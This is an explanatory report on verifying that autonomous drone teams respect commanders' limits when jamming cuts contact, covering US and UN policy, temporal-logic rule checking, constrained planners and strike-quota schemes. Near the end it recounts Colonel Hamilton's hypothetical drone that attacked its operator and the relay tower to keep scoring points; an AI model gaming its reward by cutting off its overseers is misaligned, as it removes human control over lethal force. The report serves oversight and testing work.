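# Testing whether drone teams stay within delegated authority and commander's intent while out of contact

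## What a drone team may decide once contact is lost

A drone team is a group of uncrewed aircraft or weapons that exchange data and divide tasks among themselves, without a person assigning each task. Armed forces are building such teams for places where radio links fail because of enemy jamming or distance. Before launch, a commander sets the mission's purpose and limits what the team may attack, where, and for how long. Contact is lost whenever commanders and operators can reach only some of the drones or none of them. Nobody can fully correct the team then, so people need to find out beforehand, on a test range or in a simulator, whether it would break a limit.

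Such a test scores the team against the limits set for it, so this section starts with those limits and the policy behind them.

### A mission with six drones

In an invented mission, a commander launches six drones at 01:00 into a box of land 20 km long and 10 km wide. Each drone carries one munition. The approved targets are an air-defence radar and the missile launcher that works with it. The team may make at most two strikes, and a miss counts as a strike. A hospital stands 2 km from the launcher, and the team may not hit it or anything within 500 metres of it. All attacks must be over by 02:00, because helicopters carrying wounded soldiers will cross the box at 02:30.

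Jamming begins at 01:20, and the operator loses contact with all six drones. Ten minutes later, the drones start to lose contact with each other too. They end up in two groups of three on opposite sides of a ridge, and the groups cannot exchange data.

In that story, the team's delegated authority is the set of decisions the commander has allowed it to make without asking again: which drone searches where, which one attacks the radar, and when within the hour. Adding a third target or finishing at 02:10 would exceed that authority. The mission bounds are the box, the deadline and the list of permitted activities. The no-strike area is the hospital and the ground around it. The split into two trios is a partition, and it prevents each trio from finding out how many of the two permitted strikes the other has already used.

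Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and against what a force may use its weapons. Here they might allow attacks on any enemy air-defence equipment. The team also needs an engagement approval, which is a human decision that it may attack a given target, or group of targets, under stated conditions. If a second radar switches on at 01:40, the rules of engagement would allow an attack on it, but no approval covers it, and jamming prevents the team from reaching anyone who could give one. The team has to leave the second radar alone, even if it is the bigger threat to the helicopters.

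That result may look perverse given the commander's intent, a short statement of a mission's purpose, key tasks and end state that guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. The purpose here is to get the helicopters through, and a human pilot might attack the second radar for that reason and explain the decision afterwards. The six drones may use intent only to choose among actions the commander has already permitted, or to do less. For example, if a radar they are permitted to strike has caught fire by itself, striking it would serve no purpose.

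### What the American directive requires

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense (DoD) Directive 3000.09. Its current public text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It covers armed systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically, and excludes unarmed platforms. It has no section on teams, so a drone team falls under its general rules for "weapon systems".

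Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b), which matters most for the six drones, requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a system will complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints, consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A system that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

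The paragraph gives a drone that cannot stay within its limits two options, to stop or to ask the operator, and jamming removes the second. A drone that sends a question at 01:35 gets no answer. It can circle and wait without harm, but when its fuel or time runs out, it has to stop anyway. Under the paragraph, a team that nobody can reach must therefore stay within the limits or stop.

The paragraph applies when a system cannot keep to its constraints, so losing the link does not by itself require the team to stop. If the team can still hit the radar before 02:00, inside the box and well away from the hospital, it may continue without contact. But the drones' own software has to work out whether it can, and the jamming may have corrupted the data it relies on. If a drone's position estimate is off by 600 metres, its onboard check may place the aim point outside the no-strike area when it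 is inside, and then nothing stops the attack. The partition creates a different problem, because a trio with no news from across the ridge cannot show that its next strike is within the cap of two. On a strict reading it has to stop, but the paragraph gives no guidance on that kind of doubt.

The directive's glossary makes clear that stopping is not always the right response. It lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes of "failure", along with coding errors and decoys. It says that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not removing risk "by never engaging targets". A team that flew home at the first sign of interference would be safe but would not do what its commander sent it to do.

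An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, though the glossary does not define "rules of engagement" or "commander's intent". Hitting the hospital would clearly count. A third strike, on a radar that is already wrecked, probably would not, because the radar was an intended target. That strike would still break an operational constraint under paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b), so testers who counted only unintended engagements would miss it.

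Section 3 of the directive requires realistic developmental and operational testing against adversaries who adapt, however the Pentagon buys the weapon. The testing must include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". This is about as close as the directive comes to addressing teams, because emergent behaviour arises from how parts interact, and a tester may miss it when examining one part alone.

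The directive also requires additional tests of each new or revised "operating state", a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status, if the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation orders them. "Out of contact" could reasonably count as one such state, and "out of contact and split in two" as another. A software update that changed what the six drones do in either state could therefore require new trials. Section 3 doesn't specify the number of runs, the length of jamming or a tolerable rate of violations, but elsewhere the directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

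### Who chose the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of whether they have a radio link. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, while a semi-autonomous one is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A fire-and-forget missile with no link after launch can still be semi-autonomous, provided its users employ it in a way that makes the seeker likely to find only the selected target.

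By that test, the six drones are semi-autonomous, because an operator selected that particular radar and launcher. The drones may search for, track and rank those targets and time the shots without help. If the order were changed to "any air-defence radar in the box", the team would be an autonomous weapon system, even with the same aircraft and code, because neither a general class of targets nor a particular model of equipment counts as a specific target group.

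The practical difference is that under DoD policy, most autonomous weapon systems need senior approval. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve them before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this for urgent military need. Before development, Section 4 requires these officials to verify, among other things, that the design keeps engagements within time, area and other parameters, and otherwise ends them or gets operator input. The fielding list has no matching item. Officials must verify more generally that tests assess performance under realistic conditions, including possible adversary actions, so a reviewer would have to look for evidence about jammed teams in those tests.

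Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, provided they have no mode in which they are intended to function as autonomous weapons. This condition is important for a team that loses contact. The 2012 version of the directive required designers to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 text cancelled that version and dropped the requirement, and neither its policy paragraphs nor its sections 3 and 4 contain a provision on lost communications.

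Part of the 2012 clause survives in the definitions. If designers intend the drones to start looking for new targets when the link drops, the weapon has an autonomous mode and is no longer exempt from review. This is weaker than the 2012 clause, which prohibited such a design, because three officials can now review and approve it.

A middle category, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, lets an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive exempts some of these from review too, such as systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks. A drone team that has completely lost contact has no such operator, even if it is formally classified as operator-supervised.

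Targets also move, which makes the distinction between a chosen group and a class less clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm against a particular tank formation, which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even inside the original search area. The same problem could arise in the six-drone mission if the launcher drove off and parked among three others like it. An operator with a working link could look at the picture and decide, but if the link is lost, the approval given before launch has to cover the situation already.

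How much existing weapons decide alone depends heavily on how people use them. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack cycle alone, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. That decision requires a link to the drone at the moment of attack. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators chose the final target groups, while the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2, which attacked convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the Kargu-2 was fully autonomous, which its manufacturer, STM, disputes.

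### American policy since the spring of 2026

It is uncertain how long the 2023 text will remain in force. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. There seem to be no press reports of a new version, but this is weak evidence because the department can revise a document without announcing it.

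In April, the US military approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to fire at, without disclosing it publicly, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the revision does not provide them. Only the outdated 2018 edition is publicly available, so outsiders depend on Bloomberg's account of the revision.

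A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". When a drone team is out of contact, this can be true only if a human made those decisions before losing contact and the drones kept to them. The monitoring envisioned in the new chapter would also be unavailable.

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new unified command needs legislation. Under the memo, if Congress does not act, the secretary would delegate whatever authorities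 he already has.

### The UN talks on duration, area and number of strikes

States have debated such limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) works on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the group concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations.

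A later draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), closely resembled the orders for the six drones. It would have had states limit the scale of an operation, including the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements a system may undertake autonomously. The last of these limits corresponds to the drones' cap of two strikes. The limits were meant to let the people responsible for a weapon's use anticipate and control its effects.

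The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later summarised it at a preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides an automatic transcript of that meeting. He listed a requirement for control and human judgment, measures for exercising it, and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. He did not discuss duration or numbers of engagements, so it is unclear from his summary whether the final report kept the December list.

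Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes that weakened the text, and that the final version dropped its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. This is a loss for anyone who tests weapons, because trials can measure predictability and reliability, and an international text calling for them would have given testers something to cite.

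Two statements from the hours before adoption bear directly on teams out of contact. According to another automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a formation they identified, and not a category from which the system picks for itself. This is nearly the American distinction. Turkey stated for the record that, in its understanding, one paragraph of the report does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised earlier. That is one state's reading, but it fits the six drones after 01:20 fairly well, at least while they keep to their orders.

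The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Neither article mentions a decision on duration, area or scale. The convention works by consensus, as AP noted, so a single objecting country could keep a cap on the number of strikes out of the next text too.

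## Writing orders as rules a test can check

The six drones' orders are written in English. After a flight, a tester has a record of where each drone was from second to second, what its sensors reported, what it commanded and where its munition landed. Somebody has to turn each order into a condition that a program can compute from that record. The drones need nearly the same conditions on board, because after 01:20 they can't ask anyone what an order means.

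### From a sentence to a condition

The first step is to sort the orders into prohibitions, permissions and duties. The hospital clause and the 02:00 deadline are prohibitions. The list of approved targets is a permission, so leaving the launcher alone doesn't violate the orders. The orders contain no duty to attack, so a team that circled for an hour and flew home would comply with them. A commander who would call that a failure has to add a duty, such as striking the radar before 02:00 if the other limits allow it.

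Next, each order needs a measurable quantity. For the hospital it is a distance, but the order doesn't specify which two points to measure between. The hospital end could be the middle of the main building or the perimeter fence, which can easily be 150 metres apart on a large site. The other end could be the drone, its aim point or the point of impact. The drone's position is the easiest of these to log, but it is the wrong one to use because a drone can fly past a hospital without hitting anything.

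The condition has to cover the whole flight record, because a drone with a correct aim point at launch could pick a new one ten minutes later. The 500-metre limit must therefore hold at every impact between take-off and landing.

Finally, testers have to decide what counts as a breach. Suppose a drone aims at the hospital's generator and the munition falls 700 metres short. If the rule covers only impacts, the run passes. Testers who want to catch attempted strikes need another condition, on aim points. They also have to decide whether a dud counts as a strike. Two groups of testers who made these decisions differently could reach opposite verdicts on the same flight.

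### Always, eventually, until

Computer scientists write such conditions in temporal logic, whose formulas describe what holds over time. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) builds these formulas from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "a munition has just hit the ground". Ordinary logic joins these with *not* ($\neg$), *and*, *or* and *if … then* ($\Rightarrow$). Temporal logic adds $\mathcal{G}$ for "always", $\mathcal{F}$ for "eventually" and $\mathcal{U}$ for "until". The formula $\mathcal{G}\,\text{inside}$ is true of a flight if the drone never leaves the box, and $\mathcal{F}\,\text{hit}$ is true if the drone hits the radar at some point.

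Under the standard definition of "until", $\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}\,\varphi_2$ is true only if $\varphi_2$ eventually happens. An officer might write "no strike until approval" as $\neg\text{strike}\;\mathcal{U}\;\text{approval}$. If nobody ever approves a strike and the team never makes one, this formula is false, and the test fails a team that obeyed the order. To prevent this, the officer has to add "or no strike ever happens" to the rule.

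This basic version, linear temporal logic, deals with the order of events and has no clock or ruler. Signal temporal logic adds both. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its operators carry time intervals. Let minutes run from take-off at 01:00, let the record end at 02:30 when the helicopters cross, and let $d$ be the distance in metres from the latest point of impact to the hospital's fence. Two of the mission's rules are then:

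$$\mathcal{G}_{[0,90]}\,(\text{impact} \Rightarrow d \ge 500)$$

$$\mathcal{G}_{(60,90]}\,\neg\,\text{impact}$$

The upper formula requires every impact during the 90 minutes to be at least 500 metres from the fence. The lower one forbids any impact after 02:00. Its round bracket excludes minute 60, so a munition that lands at exactly 02:00:00 is on time.

The cap of two strikes is harder to write, because it needs a count across all six drones.

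### Scoring a near miss

A pass or fail result doesn't show how close the team came to the opposite result. Signal temporal logic can also evaluate the same formula as a number, called the robustness score. The calculation starts with the innermost parts of the formula and works outward. The score of $d \ge 500$ is $d-500$. *Not* flips the sign, *and* takes the lower of two scores, and *or* takes the higher. *Always* takes the lowest score in its time interval, and *eventually* takes the highest.

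"Impact" is either true or false, so the tester gives it a huge positive score when it is true and a huge negative score when it is false. "If there is an impact, then $d \ge 500$" means the same as "no impact, or $d \ge 500$", so its score at each moment is the higher of the two parts' scores. When there is no impact, that score is huge, so it is never the lowest of the flight. The hospital rule's score for the whole flight is therefore the smallest value of $d-500$ over all impacts.

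In an invented run, one drone hits the radar at 01:34, 3,100 metres from the fence. The launcher has driven towards the hospital, and another drone hits it at 01:57, only 640 metres from the fence. The two margins are 2,600 and 140 metres, so the run scores +140, the smaller of the two. If the second drone had hit 480 metres from the fence, the score would be −20. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states in a theorem that a positive score means the flight met the rule and a negative score means it broke the rule.

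The deadline rule, as written, still produces only a huge positive or a huge negative score. A tester can fix this by treating the clock as a measured quantity and requiring it to read 60 minutes or less at every impact. The same run then scores +3 minutes. Joining the two rules with *and* would be a mistake, because *and* takes the lower score, and whether 140 metres is "lower" than 3 minutes changes if somebody switches to kilometres. It is better to report the scores separately, or to divide each by a margin the commander considers comfortable.

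A team that never fires gets the highest possible score on both rules, which is one more reason to write down a duty as well. The score also depends only on the worst moment, so one bad impact scores the same as five equally bad ones.

Measurement error also affects the score. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that a bounded error in the recorded signal can shift the score only by a bounded amount, provided that the basic quantities change smoothly. For example, if the recorded impact point is off by at most 30 metres, a score based on distance is also off by at most 30 metres, so a run scoring +140 is still a pass. With the 600-metre position error from the earlier example, a run scoring +140 could actually have failed. "Impact" doesn't meet the theorem's condition because it jumps between yes and no, so if the log misses an impact altogether, the error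 in the score has no such limit.

### Playbooks, mission languages and checked planners

Scoring happens after the flight, but designers have also tried at least three ways to restrict what the drones can choose during it.

The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme made glide bombs that exchange data and divide up targets, using a method the laboratory behind it calls "play calling". *Air Force Research Lab's Golden Horde Swarming Weapons* (Hitchens, 2021) quotes the laboratory's explanation that a play is an established group behaviour, which the weapons can switch on or off when they meet predefined conditions. They may use only plays on a fixed, approved list. For the six drones, a play might be "one drone attacks the radar while two watch from the south", on condition that two drones agree on the radar's position. If the list has 12 plays, a reviewer can read each one and consider whether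 it could ever break a rule. The drawback is that the team has no good response to a situation that no play covers.

The Naval Postgraduate School in California has developed a mission language that describes more of the operation. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) draw a mission as a flow diagram of phases, such as search, approach, warn and attack. Each phase ends in success, failure or exception, and the outcome determines the next phase. They write rules of engagement into the diagram as success criteria, time-outs, or constraints such as safe zones and permission periods. A human must authorise lethal force, either at the time or in advance.

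The researchers came to prefer simple diagrams through experience with the school's underwater vehicles. Phoenix, from the 1990s, had a reasoning program in place of a submarine commander, and they found that in general they could not prove its missions correct. For its successor, Aries, they used a finite set of states and checked every possible outcome. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017), in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints*, call such a mission an "exhaustively testable flow diagram". The checks cover every branch in the diagram, so they can show that the vehicle never reaches "attack" without passing "target identified: success", but not that the identification was right. The work with ethical constraints was still at an early stage in 2020. It used simulated scenarios, and the researchers wrote that they still needed demonstrations for all of their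 missions.

The newest approach has a language model write the plan and a separate program check it. In *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026), the model turns an instruction into an ordered list of commands from a fixed set. The program tests each movement command against an altitude band and a boundary around the take-off point. It corrects a bad altitude and aborts a command that would cross the boundary. Because the check is plain geometry, engineers can verify it without understanding the model. *PEACE* reports recurring types of failure from 108 simulated instructions, eight of them about safety violations, but gives no success rates. The planner struggled when its detector was uncertain, and the design copes badly with targets that move after planning. The boundary also only keeps the drone inside an area, while protecting the hospital would require one that keeps munitions out.

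Other designs put the check elsewhere. *T3 Planner* (2025) computes the robustness score of a proposed plan and makes the model try again if the score is below zero. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies rules about order and timing while the model is still generating its actions. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) cites a fall in the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5% with RoboGuard, a filter for robots that language models control. That figure is second-hand, and RoboGuard checks plans only before execution, so it would miss a plan that was safe at 01:20 but became unsafe at 01:40 because the launcher had moved.

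American combat drones now in development combine some of these ideas with a human decision. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026) describes Anduril's Lattice, which breaks an operator's intent into tasks for a team, and Shield AI's Hivemind, which has independent monitors that keep the software within preset bounds. In both, the software proposes actions but does not authorise lethal force on its own. Drones that are out of contact would have to rely more on the preset bounds.

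For a team out of contact, the fixed list is the easiest to review and the least adaptable. A checked planner can handle more situations, but its guarantee covers only the quantities the checker tests. In *PEACE*, those are height and horizontal position.

### Can a weapon that picks from set plays break its rules?

Janes reported that Golden Horde only selects from set plays and "cannot violate defined Rules of Engagement". The laboratory, as quoted by Hitchens, describes the design in milder terms, saying that the weapons "abide by" predefined rules and act only from an approved list. Violations would be impossible, as Janes reported, only if the sensors, trigger conditions, loaded software and approved plays were all correct.

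The sensors are the weakest of these. In one naval scenario from Brutzman and colleagues, an adversary makes a hospital ship give off the electronic signature of a warship. A robot swarm that goes straight from sensing to attacking hits the hospital ship, which is a war crime. In the corrected version, the system compares other evidence and needs a human to authorise lethal force, and the attack does not happen. The same trick would work on land if an adversary put a fake radar emitter on the roof of the hospital in the six-drone example. If the drones mistook it for the approved radar, they would select a play approved for that target, and their log would show full compliance. A tester would find the breach only by evaluating the rule with data from the range's instruments and the hospital's true coordinates.

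Trigger conditions can go wrong even with good sensors. If a play requires "no vehicles near the target", whether that condition is met depends on what distance counts as near, the detector's threshold and how old the picture can be. Reviewers who approve the play without seeing these settings have approved only part of the drone's behaviour. The condition may also be true when the drone commits at 01:31 and false when the munition lands a minute later.

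In Golden Horde's first flight demonstration, in December 2020, the weapons picked their targets, but an improper software load kept the commands from reaching the navigation system, and the bombs struck a preset fail-safe point. Neither report describes this as a breach of the rules of engagement, but it shows that guaranteeing which play the software selects does not guarantee where the bomb lands.

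The remaining claim is that the software will not choose a forbidden action if the sensors, triggers and loaded file are right and every play is lawful wherever its conditions hold. This is still useful because it gives testers specific assumptions to attack. They can set up false emitters, feed the drones stale pictures and deliberately load the wrong file.

### What the formula leaves out

Every approach so far assumes that the formula means what the commander meant. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, show how easily this assumption can fail with the order "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". A robot may cut through A on its way to B if "while avoiding A" applies only to C, but not if it applies to both. Each reading produces a different formula, and both are correct translations.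 The researchers' program keeps both so that the user can compare the resulting routes and pick one.

Missing times cause a similar problem. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) found that the most common failure with aerospace requirements was ambiguity or missing context, where the text did not state when an action was due. Language models then tended to default to a vague "eventually". For the six drones, "return after the second strike" would become "eventually return". No finite record can prove a breach of that rule, because it sets no deadline and a drone could still return after the record ends. Even a drone still circling in the helicopters' path at 02:30 would not have broken it.

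Few officers write temporal logic, so a language model could translate their orders into it. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that language models do well on sentences with a clear condition and response, but fail persistently on some others. In *LTLGuard* (2026), one small model translated 31.4% of requirements correctly unaided and 67.1% with extra tools. With those tools, 92.8% of its formulas were grammatical, so about a quarter would pass a syntax check but had the wrong meaning. It is safer to have a language model label single facts, which *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) found the models do very well, and have an ordinary program apply the formula. Showing the models the formula did not reliably improve their own judgement of rules over time.

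Rules can also conflict. The Naval Postgraduate School's method searches orders for logical contradictions before launch, but some conflicts depend on physics. "Watch the radar until 02:00" and "be back at base by 02:05" are logically consistent, but a drone that needs 20 minutes to get home cannot obey both. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, built a filter that computes which states a drone can reach and rejects orders it cannot carry out. The filter correctly rejected an impossible mission that ChatGPT-4o had rated feasible and on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 had reached no conclusion, though all three models are now old. The researchers concede that the filter checks each part of an order separately, so it may accept two parts that a drone cannot carry out together. If rules might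 conflict in flight, someone has to rank them beforehand, and some versions of temporal logic let the author give the parts of a formula different weights.

Some legal duties may have no usable formula. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) points out that constraints state what must not happen, and that distinction (telling military targets from civilian ones) and proportionality (weighing civilian harm against military gain) are very hard to express that way. A formula such as "at least 500 metres from these coordinates" replaces part of that judgement with a decision made in advance. If the hospital later moves its patients to a school outside the circle, the formula still protects the empty building but not the school.

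A well-known thought experiment illustrates the gap between a rule and its purpose. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and attacked the operator who kept refusing permission. When told not to do that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages. Hamilton later made clear that nobody had run such a simulation, so the story is not evidence about real drones. The flaw in its imaginary rules is that an attack went ahead unless somebody said no, so a broken link counted as permission. If the rules had required a yes before an attack, the drone would have gained nothing by cutting the link.

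One way to try to close such gaps is to write the purpose down as a rule too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes encoding the rules of engagement and the commander's intent as executable clauses in a machine-readable legal document that a legal officer has reviewed. Its example is a fictional search-and-rescue exercise, and it leaves lethal weapons to a later paper. For the six drones, such a clause would have to express "get the helicopters through" in quantities the team can measure. But the helicopters cross half an hour after the last permitted strike, when the team may have no sensors left in the area to detect whether the helicopters got through.

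## Why a group can break a rule that each drone obeys

A drone can check the hospital rule and the deadline by itself because each concerns a single impact. The cap of two strikes requires a count across all six drones, which no drone can make during a partition.

### Which rules divide among the drones

Number the drones 1 to $n$, and let $r_i$ be the flight record of drone $i$, with its positions, commands and impacts. A rule for the team is then a set $C$ of permitted combinations of records. The rule is individual if somebody can write a separate condition $C_i$ for each drone such that

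$$(r_1,\dots,r_n)\in C \iff r_i\in C_i \text{ for every } i.$$

The rule "no drone enters area A" divides into one constraint per drone. Each $C_i$ is "drone $i$ never enters A", and the team obeys the rule exactly when all six drones obey their own constraints. A rule that does not divide this way is a group-level constraint.

Mixing records from different flights can show whether a rule is individual, meaning equivalent to a set of separate conditions, one for each drone. If the team obeyed the rule on Monday and again on Tuesday, we can build an imaginary flight from some drones' Monday records and the other drones' Tuesday records. The rule is individual if every such mixture, from any two flights that obeyed the rule, obeys it too. If even one mixture breaks the rule, it can't be individual, because every record in the mixture would have met its own drone's condition on the day of the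 flight.

Mixing two flights that stayed out of area A always gives a flight that stayed out of area A. The cap behaves differently. Let $x_i$ be the number of strikes by drone $i$ and $K$ the cap:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \le K.$$

A team of four drones may make at most two strikes per flight. On Monday drones 1 and 2 strike once each, and on Tuesday drones 3 and 4 do the same, so both flights stay within the cap. But Monday's records for drones 1 and 2 combined with Tuesday's records for drones 3 and 4 contain four strikes, which would exceed the cap if they all happened in one flight.

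A limit on total expected civilian harm has the same form and fails the mixing test for the same reason. If $h_i$ is the sum of the planners' harm estimates for drone $i$'s strikes and $H$ is the limit, the rule is $\sum_i h_i \le H$. A limit on each strike separately, such as "no strike with an expected harm above 0.5", passes the test.

A duty such as "someone must keep watch on the road" needs at least one drone on watch at every moment $t$:

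$$\forall t\;\exists i:\ \text{watch}_i(t).$$

Suppose drone 1 watches and drone 2 searches on Monday, and they swap roles on Tuesday. Drone 2's Monday record and drone 1's Tuesday record, taken together, show both drones searching and neither watching.

Confirmation rules are the odd case. Suppose that drone $i$ may strike object $o$ at time $t$ only if another drone has independently identified it:

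$$\text{strike}_i(o,t)\Rightarrow \exists j\ne i,\ \exists s<t:\ \text{identified}_j(o,s)\ \text{independently of } i.$$

If drone $i$ logs the messages it receives, a tester can see from its record alone that another drone's report arrived before the strike. But the record does not show whether the other drone was independent, and the rule's protection depends on that independence.

### Six strikes under a cap of two

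Suppose that at 01:30 the terrain splits the six drones into three pairs instead of two trios. No drone has fired yet. Each pair carries two munitions and has the same order to make at most two strikes.

At 01:40 the northern pair hits the radar and then the launcher. The southern pair has received no report of this, and its sensors can't distinguish a damaged radar from a working one, so at 01:43 it hits both targets again. The eastern pair does the same at 01:50. All six strikes land on approved targets, inside the box, before 02:00 and far enough from the hospital. Each pair's log shows two strikes out of two permitted, so a tester who grades the three logs separately will pass all three.

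More generally, if the team has made $s$ strikes that every drone has recorded, and then splits into $g$ subgroups, the total can reach

$$s+g(K-s),$$

unless munitions run out first. With no strikes before the split, three pairs can reach six. With one strike before it they can reach four, and with two they can't exceed the cap at all. An early loss of contact is therefore the worst kind for this rule.

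A working radio link reduces the problem but does not remove it. If one drone reads the shared count and finds one strike left, another can read the same count before the first fires, and both may then fire. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) reports measurements of this effect on a counter copied to three Amazon data centres in the United States and Europe. The counter started at 6,000, and programs checked that something was left before subtracting from it. With ordinary counters, the programs still subtracted more than 6,000 in total, and the excess grew as more programs ran. Those data centres were in contact throughout, with delays of a fraction of a second, whereas for drones behind a ridge the delay can last for the rest of the mission.

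Errors can also arise when drones regain contact. The simplest shared counter keeps the last value written. If two separated pairs each make one strike, each pair writes "1", and the merged counter reads 1 instead of 2. The team then appears to have a strike left when it has none. Balegas and colleagues keep a separate tally for each site. When two copies are merged, each tally takes the larger of its two values, and the total is the sum of the tallies. Receiving the same report twice therefore doesn't change the total. A team of six drones would need one tally per drone.

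### Quotas and the strikes they give up

The cap can survive any split if the planners divide it beforehand. Give drone $i$ a quota $q_i$, and choose the quotas so that they sum to no more than the cap. If every drone stays within its quota, then

$$\sum_i x_i \le \sum_i q_i \le K.$$

The quotas have to be assigned to individual drones, because nobody knows in advance which drones will still be in contact with each other under jamming. In this mission, two of the drones would be allowed one strike each and the other four would be allowed none.

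Database designers have used this idea for forty years. *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) describes a company closing a deal on several continents over unreliable lines. An escrow officer moves the money for the deal into a special account at the start. If one of the sites is then cut off, only that money is stuck, and the company carries on its usual business with the rest of its funds. O'Neil's database grants a reservation only if it could honour that reservation at any later time, whichever earlier reservations go ahead. The same caution would suit a drone that has begun an attack but might still abort, so its strike has to count as used until the drone has definitely called it off.

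Balegas and colleagues extended the method to sites with no central authority. In their example, a counter stands at 40 and must not fall below 10, so three sites each get ten of the 30 rights to subtract one. A site can use its own rights without asking anybody, and it can transfer spare ones to other sites while the network works. The sender gives up a right before the receiver can use it, so if the message is lost, the right goes unused, but two sites can never both use it. In the test that started at 6,000, this version never went past the limit. The researchers also checked a formal specification of the counter with a tool, which found no violation in the cases it generated.

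During a partition, each side of the database can keep using the rights it holds but can't transfer any to the other side. A drone team could likewise shift its two strikes to the drones nearest the launcher until 01:30, but would then have to keep whatever allocation it had made.

Applying stock counters to weapons is an inference that neither O'Neil nor Balegas and colleagues make, and one useful feature doesn't carry over. If a data centre fails for good, the others can recover its rights, because the counter records which data centre held them. When a drone goes silent, the others can't tell whether it has crashed or is on the far side of the ridge and about to fire. If they take over its strike while it is still able to fire, the team can make three strikes and exceed its limit. So they have to write that strike off for the rest of the mission.

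The bigger loss comes from quotas held by drones that can't reach a target. Suppose that after the split each pair can reach only its own third of the box, that the radar and the launcher are each in a random third, and that the two drones with quotas, of one strike each, are in different pairs. The team can hit both targets only if each pair with a quota has one of them within reach, which has a 2 in 9 chance. The chance that it can hit exactly one is 6 in 9. In the remaining 1 in 9, both targets are within reach of only the pair without a quota, which may not strike either. The average is 10/9, or about 1.1 strikes out of the two that the commander permitted.

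The quotas might not have been necessary in that case. With each target in reach of only one pair, the team could have exceeded the cap only by missing and trying again. But a pair can't tell from its own third of the box that it is in such a case, so it has to hold fire anyway.

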